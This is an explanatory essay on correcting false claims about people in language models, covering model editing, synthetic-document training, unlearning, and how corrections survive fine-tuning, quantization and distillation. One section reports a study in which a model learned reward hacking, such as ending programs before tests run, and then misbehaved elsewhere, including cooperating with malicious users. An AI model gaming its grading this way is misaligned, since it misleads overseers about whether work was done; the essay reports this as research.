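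This is some evidence that the model wasn't internally rejecting what it said. But the lens can only detect doubt expressed in words on the list, and a model could represent a claim as belonging to one particular conversation without representing it as false. This may have happened here, because the belief depended on the tag and was less resistant to user objections than a belief from ordinary document training. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that penalising mentions of the tag makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret as belief.

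For a correction, it would be more useful to look for the old answer. If the lens showed the wrong year while the model was writing the right one, the wrong year would still be having some effect. Not finding it would be weaker evidence that it was gone, since it might reappear when the model was asked a different question.

### What else ought to change

All these tests assume that we know how a model with the new belief should behave. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues doubt this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, which lists twelve open problems. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a rational person should revise their other beliefs after changing one, without agreeing on a general rule. A new fact is usually compatible with several different revisions.

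Suppose a model gives a woman's year of birth as 1980 and the year she left school as 1998, and engineers correct the year of birth to 1970. If the model had worked out the school date from the year of birth, it should now give 1988. If it had learned 1998 from a reliable article, perhaps she left school at 28 and the date should stay.

Suppose that people born in 1970 are 100 times as likely to have left school in 1988 as in 1998. Without other evidence, the odds for someone born that year are 100 to 1 in favour of 1988. If an article then gives the year as 1998, and its source was 100 times as likely to print that if the person left in 1998 as if they left in 1988, the two years become equally probable. The right revision therefore depends on the evidence behind the other belief, which an engineer can't look up in a model's weights.

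Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset from Wikidata for which an ideal reasoner's probabilities are known. They compared an edited model's probabilities with these and found that the model fell short. Nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities for everything a commercial chatbot has learned.

The objection is strongest when an edit introduces a falsehood. There is no fact, for example, about what would stand in the Space Needle's place in Seattle if it were in Paris. Slocum and colleagues deal with this by describing in advance what else would be true. Their account of the false law of gravity can specify, for instance, whether a year on Earth keeps its usual length. Rectification is easier in this respect because the related facts already exist. The woman left school in a particular year, which she can probably prove. An engineer may not know every related fact, but the corrected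 model still has a definite standard to meet.

A useful test doesn't have to settle what belief is. Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. This is a sensible standard for someone a chatbot has misdescribed, since the harm comes from what the chatbot writes and recommends. If it gives the right date, calculates the right age, and keeps to both when a user objects, little of practical importance seems to be missing. But the standard is reliable only to the extent that the tests cover a wide range of behaviour.

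### A belief that did not guide later learning

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) found a gap in that range when it tested whether a belief from synthetic documents would affect what a model learned afterwards. The study focused on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Earlier research had found that models that learn to do this may start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. Telling the model during training that such tricks are acceptable can prevent this.

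Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could convey the same message in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens in total, that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. This was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The model then passed belief tests adapted from their tests. It expressed the new view when asked, applied it to related matters, defended it in debate, and judged its own reward hacking more favourably than the original model did.

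The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, where cheating was the way to score well. If the model had absorbed the documents' message, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave elsewhere. But it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, the four document-trained runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the researchers put the message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, the models cheated without misbehaving more elsewhere.

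A second experiment shows that documents can influence later learning. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results. After it learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgments much more often. The original model did not noticeably link the two subjects, but it presumably already associated cheating with other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can create a new association but may fail to override an old one, even when the model sounds convinced.

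Jose and Stastny tested one model on one set of programming problems, and they note that reward hacking may be an unusual subject. The belief they studied was also closer to an attitude than to a fact such as a date. Still, they show that a model can pass tests of generality and robustness while an old association continues to shape what it learns.

They suspect that their documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour, strengthened it. Something similar could happen with the man in Norway. Thousands of documents denying that he murdered his sons would put his name next to the word "murder" thousands of times. A model trained on them might answer correctly whenever it was asked about the crime and still associate him with it more strongly than before. Nobody has tested this. Documents about a date of birth carry less of this risk because they can give the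 right date without mentioning the wrong one.

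## Whether a correction survives later changes to the model

After a company corrects a date of birth in a model, it will usually go on changing the model, and so will its customers. Several routine changes could undo the correction:

- The company fine-tunes the model further, for instance to make it better at programming.
- Customers fine-tune it on their own data, usually by training a small adapter.
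- Someone quantizes it, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
- The company makes more corrections to the same weights.
- The company replaces the model with a new one.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Cheng and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects edits in 254 configurations. They used three editing methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND) to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to several models, drawing on two sets of facts. They then fine-tuned the edited models using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The fine-tuning data was mostly multiple-choice questions about common sense and was unrelated to the edited facts.

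The table gives the success rate of edits on zsRE (in %), where the model has to produce the new answer.

| Model and edits | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 1,000 by AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |
| Llama 2, 100 by MEMIT | 86.03 | 76.30 | 72.00 | 22.67 |
| Llama 2, 10,000 by MEMIT | 48.62 | 48.64 | 48.23 | 14.00 |
| GPT-J, 1,000 by MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
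| GPT-J, 10,000 by AlphaEdit | 89.81 | 49.97 | 23.64 | 74.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 by MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits from Llama 2 but almost none of MEMIT's 1,000 edits from GPT-J, and in GPT-2 XL it raised the success rate. An operator therefore can't predict from one model how well edits will survive in another. LoRA left MEMIT's 10,000 edits in Llama 2 intact, but fewer than half of those had worked before it was applied. Llama 3.1, the newest model in the main comparison, behaved much like Llama 2. It has only 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

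A success rate can also hide losses, because fine-tuning sometimes makes a failed edit start working. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1 \text{ and } s_i' = 0\}|}{|\{i : s_i = 1\}|}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if edit $i$ works before fine-tuning and 0 if it doesn't, and $s_i'$ is the same for the fine-tuned model. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning and 80 work afterwards. The ratio is 11% if 10 edits stopped working and none started, but 22% if 20 stopped and 10 started. Someone who has obtained a correction cares more about this ratio than about the average, because someone else's edit starting to work doesn't make up for losing their own.

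The highest ratio the researchers emphasise is 25.27%, for GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits after LoRA. That is lower than the fall in the table implies, perhaps because the table's scores include credit for partly correct answers. Another reported ratio, 20.95% for GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact after DoRA, is impossible as defined. The success rate fell only from 99.10% to 94.46%, so at most about 5.6% of the working edits can have failed. The ratio is a good measure, but the success rates in this study are safer to rely on.

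Edits to common words such as "English" or "piano" tended to last, while those to rare words tended to disappear. One edit was meant to make the model give a man's date of birth as 12 May 1977, but it answered 1 May 1977 both before and after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model favoured that date because 1 May is Labour Day, a well-known holiday.

Whether a correction survives also depends on the subject of the later training. GPT-J retained 89.87% of 100 MEMIT edits after DoRA training on common-sense questions, but 75.56% after the same training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. This suggests that a routine update on recent news could be more likely to undo a corrected date of birth than training in reasoning or style would.

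### Why edits wear away

AlphaEdit writes its changes into directions the model hardly uses for other facts. According to Cheng and colleagues, this may be why its edits are so easy to remove. The fine-tuning loss barely depends on those directions, so training can overwrite the edits without making the model worse at its new task.

That explains why nothing stops the overwriting, but not what causes it. In its simplest form, training changes a layer only along the directions of the keys that appear in the training text, so it should leave unused directions alone. Changes could still reach those directions in at least two ways. LoRA starts with random numbers in the matrix $A$, so the changes it makes point partly along unused directions. Common training algorithms also rescale the change to each weight separately, which alters the overall direction. Cheng and colleagues did not test which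 of these mechanisms, if any, is responsible.

Their measurements of activations suggest, more generally, that edits can be lost because they are small, local adjustments and later training shifts everything around them. Fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. The edits that survived had moved the activations further than the edits that didn't.

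Facts learned in pretraining tend to survive later training better than edited ones. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, took facts that a model knew confidently, replaced 50 of them with false ones and left 100 alone. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, after removing any text that contained key words from these facts. After training on questions and answers, Llama 3 8B still gave 37.4% of the answers edited in with ROME and 82.4% of the untouched ones. With MALMEN, a learned editor similar to MEND, the figures were 81.5% and 81.7%. In GPT-2 XL, however, MALMEN's edits were less durable when the later training consisted of short factual statements.

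The model's confidence in a fact did not predict how long the fact would last. In an analysis of ROME, the edited model gave the new answers a probability above 99% and the untouched facts about 60%, but the untouched facts lasted longer.

Wen and Zhang also found that when an edit was lost, the model rarely went back to its original answer. For example, they edited GPT-2 XL to answer that Apple, not Microsoft, developed Windows Mobile 6.5. After two passes through the training data, its most probable answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. If a corrected date of birth were lost in the same way, the chatbot might give a third date, and checking only for the old error would miss it.

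They suggest that facts learned in pretraining last because the training data states them in many different wordings, while an edit usually relies on one. If so, a correction made by training on varied synthetic documents should last longer than one made with ROME or AlphaEdit, though neither study tested this.

The two studies disagree about whether freezing layers helps edits survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang made single edits in an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of its 48. The edited facts survived as well as the unedited ones. Cheng and colleagues put 1,000 AlphaEdit edits into Llama 2 and fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited, and success on CounterFact still fell to 60.30%. They concluded that this was worse than fine-tuning every layer, for which they report 90.55%. But 90.55% is also the GPT-2 XL result in their main table, which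 lists 56.90% for Llama 2. Freezing the edited layers therefore probably made little difference. The studies may disagree because Cheng and colleagues also trained the layers below the edit. This changes the keys that reach the edited layer, so the person's name may no longer trigger the correction.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could restrict which layers its customers train, though the model would then be able to learn somewhat less. It can't impose this limit on people who download the weights.

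### Correcting a correction

Sometimes a correction is itself wrong, or the fact changes. Gu and colleagues tested whether a model can take a second and third edit to the same fact. They had already edited 1,000 right answers into Llama 3 8B. They replaced these with false answers, then put the right ones back. After each round, they repeated their test, offering the model its original answer and the latest one.

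| Picks the latest answer (%) | First edit (right) | Second edit (false) | Third edit (right again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The third edit used the same answers as the first but worked less well, particularly with AlphaEdit. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave residues in the weights that make it harder to restore an earlier state.

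The evidence on whether a correction survives later changes to the model is mixed. When given a passage supporting its original answer, the AlphaEdit model returned to the right answer more often after the third edit to a fact (13.5%) than after the first (5.9%). By then the model had received 3,000 edits, so some of this weakening of the edits may come from the general damage that a long series of edits causes, which would have happened even if the later edits had concerned other facts.

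*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes another way an old fact can persist after a model is fine-tuned on an updated one. The model gave the new answer when asked, but it could accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them. It also lost the ability to verify facts at a very different rate from the ability to state them. A company that checked only the facts its chatbot stated could miss a change in which claims it would accept from users.

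To avoid such residues, a company could keep a copy of the unedited weights and apply its full list of corrections to that copy whenever the list changes, instead of making further edits to the edited model. Newer editing methods are fast enough to make this practical.

### How unlearned facts return

Unlearning has a similar weakness. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of facts, retrained it on four fifths of each set, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so the retraining could not teach the model the answers to the test. The model still reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

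Two of the three methods did better on random birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning, less than 35% of the accuracy came back. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored up to 31.2% on the multiple-choice test, so little or nothing had survived. But this result probably overstates how well the methods work, because facts from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A public figure's date of birth would usually come from pretraining, so tests such as TOFU, which first teach a model about invented people, may overestimate how easily such a fact can be removed.

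Someone who knows none of the forgotten facts can still restore them. *DurableUn* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 examples of general instructions. When the unlearning had been done with gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 0.028 to 0.436. With the study's own method, which trains the model to keep forgetting when its weights are rounded, accuracy fell from 0.040 to zero.

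Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which harmless texts are most likely to restore forgotten facts. They made a Llama model forget facts about ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, including their names. Then they fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors, or on questions about different authors with the same wording as the forgotten ones ("What is the full name of the author born in…"). The questions about different authors were much more effective at restoring the forgotten names. In one case, they restored the names within a few steps, while the other facts about the same authors had no effect.

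This happens because most of the words in an answer are boilerplate. If every answer to be forgotten begins "The full name of the author is", unlearning can reduce its loss by making that phrase unlikely, with little effect on the name that follows. Later training on other people's names makes the phrase likely again, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name. A firm that fine-tuned a chatbot on its staff directory, with a line such as "She was born on…" for each employee, might bring back a stranger's unlearned date of birth.

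Yoon and colleagues remedied this by having a language model rewrite the questions to be forgotten in many different forms before unlearning. With enough unlearning steps, the names did not return at any point during the later fine-tuning, and the model also kept more of its other abilities.

Yoon and colleagues also tested training the model to refuse, and found it far more vulnerable than unlearning. This is a problem for the man in Norway, because teaching a model to answer that it has no information about him looked like the best available remedy. Varied wording might help with refusal training too, but they used it only with unlearning.

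### Rounding the weights

Quantization involves no new training at all. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 with four bits and about 1.56 with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. With four bits, both values become 25 and the change disappears. With eight bits they become about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives.

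Unlearning methods make small changes to a model's weights to protect its other abilities, so rounding the weights can undo the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues found that, across the methods that included such protection, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding to four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference. More sophisticated ways of rounding to four bits did not preserve the unlearning any better.

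Since then, researchers have tried to make the changes survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates them in selected layers, so that more of the affected weights move by at least half a step. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weight values that can shift slightly, as they do in rounding, without the model recovering what it forgot. It reports that this requires perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

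*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests a method called MASC on MUSE, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. Rounding to four bits raised the model's score on questions about forgotten news articles by 9.43 points, to 28.80, and lowered its score on forgotten books by 5.42 points, to 25.48. Both scores are below those Zhang and colleagues measured for models never trained on the texts (33.1 and 28.9). Recovery through rounding is therefore a fault of particular methods, and developers can avoid it.

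Another approach, described in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations while the model runs. Its results at four-bit and eight-bit precision were mostly within 0.01 of each other. But anyone who copies the weights without this extra step gets the original model, as they would with an output filter.

These experiments all concern unlearning. A correction made by editing could disappear in the same way if it spread a small change over many weights. ROME and MEMIT concentrate their changes in one or a few layers, which should help their corrections survive.

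### Teaching a new model from the corrected one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a more durable remedy. In distillation, a new student model learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of an existing teacher model. Companies already use this to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues used a model that had already undergone unlearning as the teacher and started the student from random weights. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, it picks up the teacher's behaviour without the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights.

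An experiment with English and Korean shows why starting from random weights matters. The researchers trained one small model on both languages and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English model learned it. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English model learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. So two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how quickly later training restores a removed ability.

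Distilling into random weights costs a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning harder but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which would spare a company most of the search for passages about a person.

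The main experiments used models with about 100 million weights and removed whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication. A fact about one person poses a new difficulty, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the texts used for distillation, and ordinary web pages would rarely or never mention the man in Norway. The student would probably not inherit a hidden murder story, but it might not inherit the correction either, and could make up a story of its own. A company would have to include questions about him in the distillation data.

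### When a new model replaces the old one

A new model trained from scratch doesn't reuse the old weights, so it lacks any corrections made to them. If the company trains it on the same data, it may learn the wrong date of birth again from the same newspaper article or from copies on other websites.

A confabulation needs no such source, so the new model could also invent another story about the man in Norway. News reports about his complaint repeated the murder story to explain that it was false, and the next model may train on them. Most of these reports will do no harm if the model learns the correction along with the story, although Slocum and colleagues' models often believed documents labelled as false. The risk here is probably smaller because those documents contained arguments for the claim and the news reports don't.

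To keep a correction in force from one model to the next, a company would have to keep a record of it that doesn't depend on any one model. The record would need to contain the false claim, the true answer with the evidence for it, enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name, the questions that produced the error, and any relevant passages the company had found in its training data. The company could reuse synthetic documents unchanged in the next model's training, but it would have to recalculate an edit made with ROME or AlphaEdit, because these methods calculate the edit from the old model's activations and weights.

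Such a record would be sensitive because it would list false accusations against named people, yet the company would have to share parts of it with customers. Customers who have merged their own adapters into the old weights have separate copies of the model, which don't change when the company replaces its own copy. If a customer keeps its adapter in a separate file, the company can correct the weights the adapter is applied to, but the adapter was trained with the old weights and might weaken the correction.

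The company should test a new model for the old error before correcting it again. A later model may be better at answering "I don't know", and if it no longer produces the murder story, documents denying that story could do more harm than good.

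## What else changes when one fact is corrected

An edit that makes a model give the corrected date of birth every time can also change its other answers about the same person or a namesake, reduce its general ability, or alter how it distinguishes true statements from false ones. Engineers have to test for each effect separately, because a model can pass one test and badly fail another.

### Other facts about the same person

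ROME and its successors compute an edit from the key at the end of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key in "Max Schrems was born on" can't depend on the words after the name. "Max Schrems works as" therefore produces the same key, so an edit to one of these facts also acts on the other.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured the damage in an artificial world where they controlled every fact. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations between them, trained small models to get about 99% of the facts right, and then changed single facts with ROME. The table covers the version of this world that is closer to real knowledge, with a few well-connected entities and many obscure ones.

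| Model | Facts about the same subject still right | Facts with the same relation still right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 48% | 99.9% |
| 12 layers | 25% | 99.9% |
| 24 layers | 17% | 99.8% |

If real models behaved like this, an edit to Schrems's date of birth would leave other people's dates unchanged but could make the model wrong about his profession. The usual locality tests would miss this because they only use questions about other people. Most of the errors were neither the old answer nor the edit's new object. In the 12-layer model, the old answer stayed more probable than the new object for 82% of the facts about the same subject, but only 25% of those facts were still right.

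Edits to well-connected entities did more harm overall, perhaps partly because there are more facts about such entities that an edit can damage. Facts with a relation similar to the edited one were also more likely to change. These models were tiny and every name was a single token, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

When a model needs several corrections, a later edit can disturb an earlier one. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this related knowledge perturbation in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. They used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits fixed but making one, two or three per subject. The more edits each subject received, the less often the edits worked, while scores on unrelated facts stayed the same. Tests based on CounterFact would rarely reveal this, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues built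 a new test set, S2RKE, with 4.9 records per subject.

They then ran series of edits in which the last edit was about either the same subject as the first or a different one. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. The drop was small with fine-tuning and MEND, but their edits had worked less well to begin with. Making all the edits in one batch didn't avoid the problem.

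This happens because the two edits share a key, and the edited layer can return only one value for a given key. The first edit sets that value so that the model gives the first new answer. The second edit replaces it, and the procedure that finds the replacement doesn't check whether the model still gives the first answer.

Duan and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, whose formula protects the keys of earlier edits. With a shared key, that protection works against the new edit. If $m$ earlier edits used the same key $k$, the formula gives

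$$\Delta k = \frac{n}{1 + (m+1)\,n}\; r$$

where $r$ is the change the engineer wants and $n = k^\top P k$ measures how much of the key remains after the projection. A first correction ($m = 0$) can receive nearly all of the intended change if $n$ is large. A second receives less than half of it, and a fifth less than a fifth, unless the other edited layers make up the difference.

This complicates the idea of correcting a person's age, school years and star sign separately, since all of those edits would share one name. The murder story also contains several claims about one man.

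### People who share a name

The shared key also creates a risk for people with the same name. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023), a study of how models cite their sources, gives the example of Anne Hathaway, the name of both an actress and Shakespeare's wife. It tells them apart by their Wikidata identity numbers. A language model has no such numbers, so a question that starts with the bare name produces the same key for both women. An edit to the actress's date of birth could therefore cause the model to give a twentieth-century birth date for Shakespeare's wife.

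Words before the name, such as "Shakespeare's wife", change the key, but ROME averages the key over 50 random openings, which removes most of this information. An engineer could instead use openings that describe the right person, but the correction would reach fewer users because many people type only the name.

Neither Takahashi and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues tested whether correcting a fact about one person changes what the model says about another person with the same name, so the size of this risk is unknown. A misdirected edit could do more harm than an output filter that blocks the shared name, because the edit makes the model state something false about the second person rather than only withhold information about them.

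### General ability as edits accumulate

Takahashi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which even a single edit could make a model collapse and lose its ability to do other tasks. Most single edits do much less damage, and the bigger concern has been what happens when edits accumulate.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing at a realistic scale. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 questions and answers based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They applied these changes in eight rounds to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and compared editing with two simpler approaches. Retrieval stores the new facts outside the model and adds the two most similar entries to each prompt. Continued fine-tuning trains a small LoRA adapter on each round of changes.

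ROME and MEMIT broke the model within a few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edits in added memory, fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates. Retrieval did best by far. It was nearly perfect on the original questions and scored 79% on rewordings. It at most doubled the time to answer. It hardly helped with two-step questions, partly because the search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time.

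Fine-tuning worked well for about 100,000 updates, but performance then declined, in some tests to below the starting level. When Thede and colleagues blended each new adapter with the previous one, accuracy held up across all eight rounds. So the simpler approaches beat the specialised ones, though they did not test AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit.

Like an output filter, however, retrieval leaves the old falsehood in the model.

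General benchmarks measure lost ability more directly. MMLU, for example, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B from two studies. The first three rows come from *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026), and the last three from *ManiEdit* (2026), which tested edits of free text instead of short facts.

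| Method | Edits | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, cautious settings | 1,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 62.8% | 27.5% |
| ManiEdit | 500 | 70.4% | 64.9% |
| AnyEdit | 100 | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| RECT | 100 | 70.4% | 9.3% |

A score of 9% is worse than guessing and probably means that the model no longer gave usable answers. MEMIT did little damage here, but it reduced another model, Mistral 7B, to 24.3%. In Anand's failed runs, every edit still counted as successful and the locality test results looked normal, so a company that checked only those scores could release a badly damaged model. However, Anand used fewer sample texts than usual to calculate how to protect the model's other knowledge, which may have put MEMIT and AlphaEdit at a disadvantage.

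Some newer methods preserve a model's abilities through many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B largely kept its scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits with UltraEdit, RLEdit or the new StableEdit. With *HiEdit* (2026), a model stayed close to its original level on most tasks after 10,000 edits and still did well after 20,000. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that its method, GEdit, also preserved performance through 10,000 edits, while models edited with AlphaEdit and several other methods often fell to near-random scores. But the paper used only 200 MMLU questions, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

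Such results may not hold under other test conditions, as one method, MOSE, shows. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE and reported that it preserved general abilities over a long series of short factual edits. In the tests for *ManiEdit*, however, the edited model's MMLU score fell to near zero within 100 edits of free text. A provider would have to test a method on its own model with the kind of corrections it receives.

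*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) links the loss of ability to growth in the edited weights. Each edit adds a small table of numbers to the weights. The sum of 10,000 equal-sized edits is about 100 times as large as one edit if they point in unrelated directions, and 10,000 times as large if they point the same way. Methods that only restrain this growth could still fail after thousands of edits. Methods that produce the same result as making all the edits in one large batch preserved general ability after 10,000 edits. This supports recalculating the whole list of corrections from the original weights.

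Training on synthetic documents can cause problems of its own. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer report that 2 to 10% of answers from the model gpt-oss-120b ended in gibberish, while Kimi K2.5's almost never did. They also saw lower scores on general benchmarks. In a comment on the article, a member of another team said that the team's models kept their abilities when trained on the documents before the final chat training. That order takes more computing because the chat training has to be repeated afterwards.

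### Looking for changes nobody listed

Locality tests can only find damage to the facts on their lists. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, propose a way of searching more widely without writing new questions. Their test, EVK-Bench, converts a prompt about an edited fact into the lists of numbers that the model takes as input, and adds random noise:

$$\tilde E = E + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

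Here $E$ is the original input and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Adding noise to the tokens of the subject's name imitates a question about a similar subject, and adding it to the relation imitates a different question about the same subject. The test runs the model on the same noisy input before and after editing and compares the final activations by cosine similarity, which is 100% when they point in the same direction.

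The researchers made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.6% of cases. However, similarity fell to 83.3% on the noisy inputs and to 74.0% on ordinary text prompts related to the edited facts.

These figures are hard to interpret. A noisy input may not correspond to any real sentence, and a shift in activations doesn't always change an answer. Some change near the edited fact is also desirable, since the correction should apply when the fact is reworded. EVK-Bench can therefore show that an edit had wide effects, but not which of them are errors.

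Liu and colleagues also built a remedy that penalises an edit for changing the model's predictions on noisy inputs. It raised the similarity score by only about one percentage point, to 84.4%. The score for leaving related facts unchanged rose more, from 77.2% to 80.0%, while success on rewordings fell slightly.

### Deciding which documents to trust

Anand found damage that neither MMLU nor a list of neighbouring facts revealed. He asked whether editing 1,000 facts would affect how a model treats documents about other facts. For each of 174 unedited facts that Qwen2.5 7B knew well, he showed the model various passages and computed

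$$M = \log p(\text{passage's rival answer}) - \log p(\text{remembered answer})$$

Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others presented a rival answer as a real update, as a plain false claim, or with made-up authority. A positive $M$ means the model favours the rival answer, and a value far from zero means it strongly favours one answer over the other.

Editing reduced how much $M$ for false passages varied from fact to fact. The spread fell by 36% with cautious LoRA training and by 38% with MEMIT. The LoRA model became less ready to follow passages and the MEMIT model more ready, but both were worse at distinguishing when to follow one. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

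The evidence is stronger for MEMIT than for LoRA. LoRA left the model's MMLU score unchanged but roughly tripled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Random weight changes that raised perplexity almost as much did nearly as much harm to the model's judgment, so general damage may explain most of the LoRA result. MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly, yet it harmed the model's judgment more than random changes that cut the MMLU score to 37%.

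Anand then gave the models search results that included a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after LoRA. Real searches would seldom return such a mixture, but the test is directly relevant to the man in Norway, because ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began to search the web. If OpenAI edited thousands of facts about other people into ChatGPT, the model might become worse at choosing between an accurate article about him and a false one.

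### Telling real things from invented ones

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents can also make a model more willing to accept that something exists. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues' *Grafting* (2026), a study of moving beliefs between versions of a model. (In grafting, as *Graft organisms* explains, researchers train an adapter on an earlier version and then attach it unchanged to the finished chat model.)

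The test asks whether something is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

Sutradhar and Roger defined reality separation as the average $p(e)$ over 24 real things minus the average over 24 matching fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model with the same average for both groups scores 0. They used one set of well-known fictions, such as Hogwarts, and another of newly invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and a philosopher called Anselm Thrune.

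| Qwen3 8B | Well-known fiction | Newly invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept any fact in a tag | 0.985 | 0.842 |

The second row averages 25 models, each trained on a different false fact. These models rated real things at least as likely to be real as the original did. The whole loss came from invented things, which they rated 34% likely to be real on average, up from less than 1%. The model trained to accept facts in a tag rated them 12% likely. Its loss may be smaller because its training data included ordinary conversations. All the models scored about as well as the original on MMLU and two other general benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the change.

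The names of people a model has never read about look much like invented names. A model that accepts unfamiliar names too readily might also be more likely to make up biographies for these people, though nobody has tested this.

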